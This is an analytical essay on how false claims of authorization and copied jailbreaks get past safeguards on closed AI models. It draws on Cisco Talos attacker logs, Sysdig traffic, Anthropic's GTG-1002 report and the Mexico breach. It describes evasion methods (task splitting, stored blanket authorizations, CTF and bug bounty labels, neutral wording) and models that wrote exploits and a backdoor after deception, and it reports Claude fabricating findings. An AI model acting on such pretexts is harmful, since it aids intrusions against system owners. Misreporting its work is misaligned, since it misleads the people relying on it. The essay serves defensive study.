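# False pretexts and public jailbreaks as ways around the safeguards of closed AI models

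## What guards a closed model, and what it means to deceive one

A large language model is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. If its developer connects it to tools, it can also run commands to carry out tasks over many steps, and people then call it an agent. A model that helps a programmer find flaws in her own code can help a thief find flaws in someone else's in the same way. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures against harmful help, and people who want that help look for ways around them. Two easy ways are to lie to the model about who is asking and why, and to reuse a trick that someone else has published.

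How much a developer can do about either depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and every exchange with the model passes through the developer's service or a partner's. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can manipulate, since the attacker can remove the guardrails altogether.

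A closed model's safeguards only help while the user stays with that model. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group, of chat logs and files that attackers left on computers, describes someone who abandoned a censored model for an uncensored one, which did the job without question. Safeguards on closed models therefore matter most for tasks that closed models do better than freely available ones.

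### One request, layer by layer

A user might ask a closed model to find a way into a company's login server and say that the company has hired him to test it. Professional testers make such requests, but an intruder could type the same words.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable model, describes training Astra against jailbreak prompts and in simulated agent environments, so that it acts safely as well as answers safely. The model can judge a request only from text, which includes the request, the earlier conversation, and the files and pages it has opened. A claim such as "The company hired me" is just more text. The user could upload a contract as evidence, but a user who lies about the job can also forge the contract.

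Training affects how often a model refuses requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had generated the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran the tests with its other safeguards off. The figures therefore don't describe ordinary traffic or the service with all its safeguards on.

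Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests and answers and block those they rate as harmful. OpenAI uses two tiers: a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, then a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if it ranks as high risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the model while it writes. If that activity resembles the patterns that precede harmful content, the service pauses the answer until a separate check has finished.

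According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In Anthropic's example of the system's rules, the content of the answer determines what is allowed, so the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

In security work, the content of a request often does not show whether it is legitimate. In its list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 (a model it released in June 2026) should block, Anthropic puts penetration testing and bug bounties in the same high-risk group as breaking into systems and writing exploits, code that turns a flaw into a break-in. The company says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier cannot tell either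 from the request, so Anthropic chose to block the whole group until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. It also chose to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user receives a notice. Under this policy the login-server request should fail whether or not the story is true. An honest tester therefore loses Fable 5's help, and a dishonest one has an incentive to make the request look like debugging, which the classifiers should let through.

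Access limits rely on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners it trusted. OpenAI runs the Daybreak programme for security professionals who have passed its identity checks. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under the Daybreak tier. Approving an account does not control who later uses it or what they do with it, and OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope as risks among its trusted users.

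The last layer is review after the fact. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who can apply stricter refusals, cut the account's access or ban it. In a 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes offline classifiers more powerful than the ones it runs in real time. Reviewers can detect misuse that no single request reveals, such as ten small scripts that together make an attack tool.

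They also arrive after the model has answered, and they depend on linking related requests. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Businesses that build on OpenAI's service can attach an identifier for each end user, but when they don't, OpenAI has a harder time telling one business's users apart. OpenAI also monitors for agents that exceed their instructions, but some requests carry no conversation identifier, and the monitor cannot join them into one history. The missing identifiers would presumably hamper a search for misuse too.

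None of these layers, as the two companies describe them, includes a call to the owner of the login server.

### Pretexts, copied jailbreaks and planted instructions

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unblocks a wide range. Definitions of "universal" vary. OpenAI requires the technique to work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, while the strongest kind in Anthropic's 2025 report must extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps producing accurate help through all the exchanges a harmful project needs, in contrast to getting a model to say something toxic once.

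A pretext is a false account of the user's identity, authorization or purpose. A pretext that works counts as a jailbreak under the definition above, though a plain one. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting", but a claim that honest testers also make is not unusual. In its logs, Cisco Talos found mostly users telling the model they had permission, with no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Its companion newsletter, *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, distinguishes such claims from "sophisticated jailbreaks", as many people do.

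Someone can copy a jailbreak that another person worked out without understanding why it works. The developer can obtain the same jailbreak. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and found no material regressions. A pretext is harder to collect this way because it has no fixed wording and the model must still help people for whom the same claim is true.

Prompt injection has a different victim, because the attacker plants instructions in something another person's agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes widely on these attacks, complained that people kept confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection joins untrusted input to a prompt that an application's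 developer trusted, whereas jailbreaking subverts the model's own safety filters.

The term "prompt injection" is still used loosely. OpenAI calls prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" when the instructions come from third-party content. SC Media reports that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, counts any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including jailbreaks. NIST, the US standards institute, lists misuse separately from both kinds of injection in its 2025 taxonomy, according to the OECD's summary.

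The narrower sense is more useful for asking who deceives whom. In an injection attack, the agent's user is a victim, and the developer can train the model not to follow instructions from web pages. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test. With a pretext, the user is the one lying, and the developer can't train the model to ignore the user because it exists to follow the user's instructions.

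### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

In security, social engineering means getting past a defence by deceiving a person, as when a caller poses as an employee and talks the help desk into resetting a password. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that some experts extend the term to attacks on models because the attacker uses plain language instead of malicious code. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* compares hardening a model against false claims to training staff against fraud, and says the model is harder to train.

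Using a pretext on a model is similar in method to deceiving a help desk, but the odds are different. A caller who fails with a help desk has a worse chance the next time, because the clerk may remember the voice or warn a colleague. A model asked again in a fresh session retains nothing of the last attempt unless the developer has given it a memory. If a story works one time in twenty, telling it in twenty fresh sessions gives a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance that it works at least once, assuming the attempts are independent (on a single model they are only roughly so). One of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts allowed.

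Developers can supply some of the missing memory from outside the model. OpenAI has its monitors consider more context for users it already rates as high risk, but this doesn't help against someone lying for the first time. People can also use memory to deceive a model. Cisco Talos saw people write a false claim of blanket authorization into memory and instruction files, so that the model would process it again without anyone having to repeat it.

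A clerk who is suspicious of a caller can hang up and ring the number on file. An AI agent with web access might find a company's published rules for outside testers, but it ordinarily can't phone the client to ask whether the person making the request works for them, so it has to either answer based on the conversation or decline.

### What real permission contains

A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. The owner and the tester normally agree on a written scope first. It lists the systems the tester may attack, the dates of the test, and the actions that are off limits, commonly anything that would take a service down or expose customers' data. It also lists whom each side can call if something goes wrong.

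A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for security flaws they report. The company sets the rules and publishes a list of the systems they may test, and they have no permission to test any others. Capture the flag, or CTF, is a hacking exercise on systems that the organizers built as targets. Players prove they broke in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. None of the targets belong to anyone outside the exercise.

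Authorization allows a particular person to take specific actions on named systems. "This is for a bug bounty" doesn't identify the person, the actions or the systems, so a model that accepts the phrase as authorization hasn't established that the user has permission.

The labels are popular because each accounts for a suspicious feature of the request. If the user owns the target, which Cisco Talos counts among the most common claims in its logs, no one else's permission is needed. A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise has no victim. A bug bounty explains why someone would attack a company they have no connection with, and a penetration test can account for nearly everything an intruder does once inside, such as gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and writing exploits. Anthropic notes that testers' activities carry high risk "precisely because they are designed to emulate malicious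 activity". Security work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a cover story drawn from it closely matches what an attacker would ask for.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Leftover logs are the best record of the stories attackers tell a model and what it then does, because they preserve the attackers' own words. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models and exposed their logs by accident, so the sample consists of careless hackers. Nobody knows how many others tried the same claims and failed, so the logs cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The records are also incomplete. Cisco Talos recovered one credential thief's tools and instruction files but no conversation.

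Reports of particular intrusions document real victims and damage, but they cover only operations that somebody caught and chose to write up. Forums and public posts are evidence of what people share, sell and boast about, but not of whether it works.

Measuring how often jailbreaks succeed requires controlled tests, in which the tester also counts the failures. Even then, the results depend heavily on which requests are tested. Davies and his team needed around five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and around ten minutes for other harmful content, so a social media post announcing a jailbreak and a system card reporting strong safeguards can both be accurate about the same model. Testers may also have advantages that attackers lack. For example, many of OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's written-out reasoning and the company's safeguard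 policies.

Theory can explain why some errors are unavoidable, but not how often they happen or what resources an attacker needs to exploit them. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak. This is evidence of how officials weighed one finding under pressure, but there is no second case to compare it with. Developers have the fullest records, which cover whole accounts over months, including banned ones, and they decide how much of this material others can read.

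## What attackers' leftover chat logs and tools show

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. An attacker who accidentally exposes that computer also exposes the log. Cisco Talos collected such logs and published its analysis of them in August 2026. The collection also includes scripts, output, working notes and instruction files that attackers wrote for their agents.

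Other logs came from a hijacked server on which an intruder had installed Claude and Codex agents. The server's owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine, and *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on those files. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the intruder repeatedly described the work as an authorized red-team engagement, in which testers simulate attacks to check an organization's defences. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also relies on logs from an attacker's infrastructure. The Talos collection is broader than either because it covers many unconnected people.

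Cisco Talos sorts their activity into three groups. Some people used AI to develop malicious tools, and others used it to run fraud and similar operations on a larger scale. The rest were, or claimed to be, bug bounty hunters or penetration testers looking for vulnerabilities. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many logs it read or how many people fell into each group.

### What the attackers told the models

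Plain claims of permission were the most common approach, and they usually worked. Cisco Talos describes five kinds of evasion in all:

- claiming to own the equipment under attack
- calling the work a CTF exercise or a bug bounty
- splitting a risky project across sessions and files (task decomposition)
- writing a blanket authorization or a persona into files that the agent reads in every session
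- describing each step in neutral words instead of openly offensive ones

The ownership claims, the labels and the stored authorizations are all pretexts. An attacker who splits up the work or uses neutral words doesn't need to lie to the model, because the requests reveal too little to trigger a refusal.

The makers of the attack toolkit Hephaestus used neutral wording and split each campaign among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which was given the full objective. Cisco Talos links the toolkit to a series of compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that the models objected. Infosecurity Magazine describes the splitting method in the headline *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Cisco Talos gives no counts, so its report doesn't show whether splitting worked more often than a plain claim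 of ownership.

One man asked a model to write software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding, and said that he was testing protection he had developed for home networks. The model asked about the target, accepted his answer and wrote the tools. His later questions revealed that he was connecting Android televisions, and he seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, while he insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines. He already had working tools by then, but the objections still hindered him because he understood little of the code and had to argue with the model each time he needed a repair.

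In another pair of sessions, a Chinese-speaking user called the work a CTF exercise, but the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms. The assistant took more than 4,200 actions with its tools and found recordings that anyone could access without an account. The sites it examined had paying customers and real cameras, so it had evidence throughout that the work was not a CTF exercise.

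### The bulk mailer

Chat logs are better evidence that a user's claim mattered when the model objects at first, because a model that helps without objecting might have helped without the claim. The clearest example in the Talos collection is a conversation about a bulk mailer.

He wanted to know which addresses in some old contact lists still worked. The lists held tens of millions of records, including a list of 20 million shoppers under the name of BigBasket, an Indian online grocer. His system sent real messages in the name of Tubely, a social site active around 2010, and counted an address as working if the message was delivered. Over five sessions, a model built and repaired this system for him, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it".

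He also asked the model whether the plan was legal. It replied that a company may clean its own list of subscribers but that these people had never signed up to Tubely. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent", because a notice about an account implies that the recipient has one. When he disputed the law, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the notices would deceive people without accounts. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to Tubely's own former users, who he said numbered about 50 million. The model dropped its objection and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates".

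The names of the lists pointed to other companies. The model made his story more plausible by suggesting that someone at Tubely had merely labelled the export files that way. He had never said this, and elsewhere he described the lists as separate outside audiences. Cisco Talos also traced Tubely to the same operator and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had taken new members' address books and sent invitations to everyone in them.

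The names of the lists were reason enough to doubt him, and they appeared in the conversation itself. The model noticed the discrepancy but explained it away, so its inability to check facts outside the conversation does not account for this.

The case is limited evidence about hacking, because spam does less damage than a break-in and developers presumably train models less strictly to refuse it. A model that helps with spam might still refuse if the user tried the same tactic to get an exploit.

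### Asking for proof

Models more often resisted requests from someone who, in Cisco Talos's view, was either a novice at vulnerability research or had unethical intentions. He asked them to test companies' live systems and gave them hardly any direction beyond telling them to be creative and find something critical. The models often asked for proof of authorization. In one exchange, the model warned him that testing a company without permission would break US computer crime law, and asked for the web address of a bug bounty programme or a written scope. In another, it agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data but refused to create, change or delete anything on a live system, whether or not he was working on a bounty.

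At times the attacker got further by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. He even asked for a backdoor, a hidden way back into the target, which a bounty hunter should not need.

His claim may have been partly true, since Cisco Talos concludes that he hoped to earn money by having AI find flaws and write the reports. But a person can sincerely want bounties and still have no permission to access a particular system. Repeating "bug bounty" gives the model no new information, so it is sensible for the model to ask for the programme's address. Many programmes are open to anyone who follows the rules, and a model with web access can compare the target with the published list.

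Refusals were similarly uneven across 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil. A model refused to run someone else's exploit against a live website without written authorization, and it declined to build a credential-stealing form disguised as a message from a personnel department. In other conversations, the operator said briefly that the site or server was his own, and the model then attacked logins and worked around a firewall. One of these attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

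Some of that operator's work may have been legitimate. He worked on one client's test environment, kept spreadsheets of his tests and supplied a report with a security company's name on it. But he also acknowledged that one address belonged to a shared hosting service, not his target, and the sessions later turned to guessing passwords there. Evidence that he had a client doesn't settle whether he had permission for each attack, because a consultant can exceed a real contract.

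### A real researcher with similar files

Among the same leftovers, Cisco Talos found the workspace of a person it takes to be an honest researcher, set up for a private engagement on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. Its instruction file listed the systems open to testing, the domains off limits, the kinds of flaw the programme excluded and the payment for each level of severity, up to $1,600. It also restricted the model to tests that don't require logging in. The model cooperated without difficulty, and the researcher ended up with more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence and a draft report. Cisco Talos saw several workspaces like it.

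These files superficially resemble those of a fraud operator in the same collection, who was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. He also kept standing instructions for his model, in which he described himself as a penetration tester and declared his targets approved in advance.

The Bugcrowd file mostly listed things the model must not do, whereas the fraud operator's file contained instructions to act without ethical refusals and a blanket approval of every target. Real permission comes with limits, so a model should treat a file without any as suspect. The presence of limits is weaker evidence that permission is real, because a liar can copy the scope of a real programme, limits included, and a model can't determine from the file alone whether the programme ever invited him.

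Cisco Talos had time to examine whole workspaces but still found it hard to tell whether the people using them were working for a client or had made up a story to get past the safeguards. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader there, told IT Brew that he struggles to see a path forward, because models have to support legitimate researchers and criminals ask for the same kind of help.

Cisco Talos's main finding is that CTF and bug bounty labels unlocked a wide range of tasks with no real vetting. Some of the people who used those labels were probably telling the truth, and the model was right to help them. The lack of vetting is a weakness either way, but a count of the times a label worked, which Cisco Talos did not publish, would overstate the number of successful deceptions.

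### The operator who went elsewhere

A Spanish-speaking attacker built his whole operation around an agent with a permanent persona, a "black-hat pentester" named Alex (black-hat hackers work illegally). He was looking for flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service, apparently to get at their users' cryptocurrency. When the model he was using resisted, he spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

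In at least one case, the attacker's agent copied an app's database, which held over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. He also rebuilt a victim's app under another name, with his own control panel.

Cisco Talos cites the operator's switch to an uncensored model as an example of guardrails that engaged but accomplished little. That is a fair description of the outcome for the victims, but the first model's safeguards worked. The model kept refusing despite the operator's repeated attempts to persuade it. The uncensored model happened to be good enough for this job, so the refusal only delayed him.

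His cover story was also poor. The persona was openly a criminal hacker, which gave the model a reason to refuse, so the case can't show how the model would have responded if he had simply claimed to own the app.

### How much the Talos collection can support

The cases Cisco Talos describes are more mixed than its summary, where it writes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Models objected at some point to the denial-of-service operator, the bulk mailer, the would-be bounty hunter, the Brazilian tester and the man with the Telegram agent. Some of the other cases offer little evidence of whether guardrails worked. For instance, the conversations recovered from a cryptocurrency miner don't connect the AI with his mining tools.

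The careless attackers who expose their logs may use simple tricks. Attackers who clean up after themselves might use more elaborate jailbreaks, or fewer of them, and this collection can't show which. It also probably underrepresents failed attempts, because someone who gives up after a model refuses the first request builds no tool and leaves no server full of stolen data for researchers to find.

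Readers can't compare models either. Cisco Talos states that the weakness appeared across models and platforms, but its case histories refer only to "AI" or "the model", so a developer couldn't learn from them whether the safeguards that failed belonged to an old version or a current one.

Cisco Talos also has a commercial interest. *Talos and the evolving threat landscape* (Largent, 2026), a presentation from inside the group, lists building detection for Cisco's products among the group's tasks. Axios quotes Biasini's advice to companies, "Don't trust model guardrails", and a company that follows it will want other protection. This commercial interest is a reason to trust the individual cases more than the summary of them. Talos reported the refusals and the honest Bugcrowd researcher even though both weaken its general claim.

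What the collection does establish is that plain, unverified claims have worked, for several unconnected people and on tasks with real victims.

### Labels in the attack traffic

In *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026), Clark, director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes traces of the same behaviour in attacks on internet-facing software. When a program contacts a web server, it normally sends a short text that identifies it, called the user agent. Attackers tend to ignore this text or imitate an ordinary browser, but in these attacks it often combined the letters "ctf" with the name of the software and the catalogue number of the publicly known flaw being targeted.

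Similar labels turned up in the passwords of newly created accounts and in the names of an access key and a session on Amazon's cloud service. Clark counts ten source addresses and several independent operators. Within 18 hours, attacks from the most active address targeted five applications, four of them components for running AI models.

Clark argues that the attackers asked a coding assistant for an exploit and claimed it was for a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. Assistants tend to name things after the prominent words in a request, so words from the cover story ended up in the code, and the attackers ran it without removing them. He argues that a person writing the same tool would gain nothing from changing the label for every flaw.

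Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system he had already compromised. Gemini declined, but it gave him useful help when he claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag (CTF) security contest. He then began many of his later requests with the same story. Google could read the whole exchange because it runs Gemini itself. It shut down the hacker's access and noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

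Sysdig saw only the traffic, not the prompts. Clark considers whether the operators were working together or using the same packaged tool, but he prefers the explanation that they independently told their models the same story. The evidence for independence is weak. For several targets, the labels sent from two addresses that he attributes to separate operators matched character for character. Language models vary their wording between runs, so two people who asked separately would be unlikely to get identical strings repeatedly, while a shared tool would produce them. A second pattern, seen at two other addresses on the same day, had a fixed form with a space for the target's name, which also looks like a template.

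Ready-made tools of this kind are in circulation. Zenity (2026) set up AI servers as bait and caught three operators using them to power their attacks. Two were running the penetration-testing frameworks Strix and HexStrike AI. If Sysdig's attackers shared a tool, someone may still have used a CTF story to get a model to write it, but the story would have had to work only once, rather than once for each operator.

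A shared tool would also explain the labels in a way that Clark doesn't consider. One label gained the word "refresh" when an operator repeated an earlier attack. That looks like bookkeeping, added by a person or an agent to tell one run from another.

Another possibility is that the labels were meant for defenders. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, has observed that some legitimate scanning organizations identify themselves in their traffic so that analysts don't waste time on them. An attacker could imitate this practice. The center also describes a scanner whose requests led analysts to a page with a hard-luck story, and warns that such an appeal can win an attacker some goodwill.

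Clark replies that the labels did not affect how Sysdig classified the traffic, and that they appeared in fields where a disguise is useless. The second point holds for the passwords, which a well-run site stores only in scrambled form, but less well for the session name, which the victim's own audit log records. Clark also reports that the labels led analysts' AI tools to treat the traffic as harmless. Attackers do sometimes write text for such tools to read. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware in real operations that contained text meant to get it past AI-based security systems.

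Six of the ten addresses carried a CTF label somewhere. The other four carried only terms for a vulnerability scan or scanner, which might be a cover story or simply a description of the program.

A language model likely wrote some of this code, and it's quite possible that someone told it about a CTF exercise. The traffic doesn't show which model it was or whether it would have refused without the story. Clark refers to commercial models, but a freely available one could have written the same labels. His recommendation that companies watch for these labels is sound whichever explanation is right, though it also benefits his employer, which sells threat detection.

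### Audit language aimed at a victim's agent

Clark treats one further attack separately because the attacker used none of the CTF labels. The target was an AI agent that accepted messages from anyone on the internet and had a calculator tool with a known flaw that allowed it to run arbitrary commands. The attacker couldn't operate the tool directly, so he worded his message as a routine internal security check to get the agent to do it.

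He adapted the wording from the public advisory about the flaw, replacing its harmless demonstration with a command that would give him control of the machine.

Clark regards this as the same persuasion aimed at the target's agent, since in both cases someone makes a dangerous request sound like approved testing. It is still prompt injection because the agent belonged to the target. Clark has no message without the security-check claim to compare it with, and an agent built to calculate whatever a visitor sent might have obeyed anyway. The owner of such an agent could remove the danger by requiring visitors to log in and taking away the tool's ability to run commands, even if the model got no better at spotting lies.

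## Reported intrusions that relied on a false claim of authorization

The files attackers leave behind rarely show who all the victims were or what stopped the operation. A developer that investigates its own users can often find out more. The best-known report of this kind is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state.

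### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The operators had built a program that gave tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. A person entered a target, and Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, mostly with ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing. People intervened at a few points, for example to approve exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords on other machines. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

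Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations a second. The estimate measures effort, including work that produced nothing useful. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The operators also chose the targets and decided what to steal. The figure is good evidence that a few people could run many intrusions at once, but weaker evidence that Claude could have carried one out alone.

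To get Claude to take part, the operators said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". The framework also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, Claude therefore carried out the jobs without seeing that they were parts of an attack.

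That explanation doesn't fit everything in the same report. Claude kept its working context for days at a time, and against one technology company it searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude also created a backdoor account. A hired tester might show that an outsider can reach a database, but would have little reason to rank the client's secrets by their value to a spy. As with the bulk mailer in the Talos logs, the model had access to some of the evidence against the story.

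Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude ever objected, so readers can't tell how much persuasion the operators needed, or whether splitting up the work would have been enough without the false claim of authorization.

Anthropic says it detected the group because the attack was sustained. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pretext worked. The bans may not have ended the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could have gone on using it without Claude.

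Outside critics complained that Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intruder, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can look for in their own records. For example, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a dated list of certificates and host addresses for a different set of intrusions. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence for the link to China.

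Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the company shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. The original report also mentions sharing information with the affected organizations. Everyone else has to take the company's word. The company may have left out file fingerprints because the group's open-source tools would match those of many honest testers, but network addresses would still have been useful.

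Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaign, since admitting that intruders had used its product against government agencies could harm the company. It had less reason to play down Claude's skill, because Anthropic argues in the same report that this skill makes Claude crucial for defence.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

A few months later, someone attacked Mexican government agencies with Claude's help and left the conversations where anyone could find them. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found them while looking for traces of recent attacks. Bloomberg reported the findings in February 2026, and The Star carried the story as *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). In April, Gambit published a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. Live Science quotes the report in *Hackers used AI to steal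 hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

Bloomberg described one unknown user who was active for about a month from December 2025, but Live Science reported that a small group was active until mid-February. Gambit doesn't believe that a foreign government was involved. Its list of victims includes the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

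The attacker asked Claude to run a penetration test on the tax authority, claiming it was for a bug bounty. Claude objected when the attacker added rules about deleting logs and command history. It called these instructions "red flags" and pointed out that a real bounty hunter has to document the work to report it. This reasoning was sound and required no outside facts, because the demand for secrecy contradicted the attacker's story.

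Claude had spotted the contradiction in conversation, but it went ahead with the same project after the attacker stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook. Live Science reports that getting past Claude's guardrails took 40 minutes. Neither news account reports whether the playbook repeated the bounty claim, so it isn't clear how much the pretext contributed.

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, writes that throughout the campaign Claude questioned the legitimacy of operations, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to build certain tools. An Anthropic representative also told Bloomberg that Claude occasionally refused requests after the campaign had begun. The attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands, and Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. Occasional refusals slow an attacker down, but someone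 who can rephrase or try another route doesn't need every request to succeed.

According to Gambit, the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move between machines, which credentials would open which systems and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the April report, which describes a 17,550-line program that passed stolen data to an OpenAI model and produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly hostile questions but summarized the server data. A request to describe a server's contents doesn't necessarily reveal that the person asking has broken into it.

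Gambit first counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and government employees' credentials. Live Science adds 15.5 million vehicle registrations and several million property records. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker also sought private keys for Mexico's electronic signature. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer records can't each belong to a different living person. Some may be duplicates or belong to companies or dead taxpayers. Gambit thinks the attacker wanted government employees' identities, but Bloomberg could not establish what anyone did with them.

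Several of the supposed victims disagree. The tax authority said it found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had found none in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Clean logs are weak evidence here because the attacker had wanted logs deleted. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, reports that Mexican officials announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Bloomberg couldn't tell whether these were the same breaches.

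A second report on the water utility, Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, examines more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos, which specializes in the security of industrial systems, concluded that the attacker had compromised the utility's office network in January 2026. While exploring that network, Claude found a server connected to the water system's controls and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude then tried many passwords on the server without success, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the controls.

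Dragos also found an attack toolkit of about 17,000 lines that Claude had written and given a name ending in "APEX PREDATOR". Such a toolkit would be hard to explain as honest bug bounty work. Its techniques were publicly known, and Dragos judged that Claude mainly saved the attacker time. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had collected, so its analysis confirms Gambit's reading of the files more than it confirms where they came from.

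Gambit had reasons to want attention. It published its research together with the announcement of $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) argues that serious breaches are more likely than ever despite spending on prevention, and a spectacular breach supports that argument. But Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed the misuse of their own services and banned the accounts, which neither would have done lightly on an outsider's word alone.

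The bans may not have stopped anything. Live Science reports that the activity ended in mid-February, and Dragos reports that Gambit recovered the material in late February. If both dates are right, the attacker had probably finished before Gambit could have warned the two developers.

### Pretexts tried on Gemini

Google's reports on Gemini, like Anthropic's on GTG-1002, describe attempts as seen by the model's developer. According to Google, the hacker who posed as a capture-the-flag player kept using that story for several weeks. The November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group report that first described him also covers TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group that met refusals while developing malware. Its members then claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity.

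Unlike a bug bounty claim, an academic story asserts no permission from anyone. It gives a harmless purpose for the information, and there is no system owner for the model to request details about. The Iranian group exposed its operation when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the encryption key and the address of the server controlling its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

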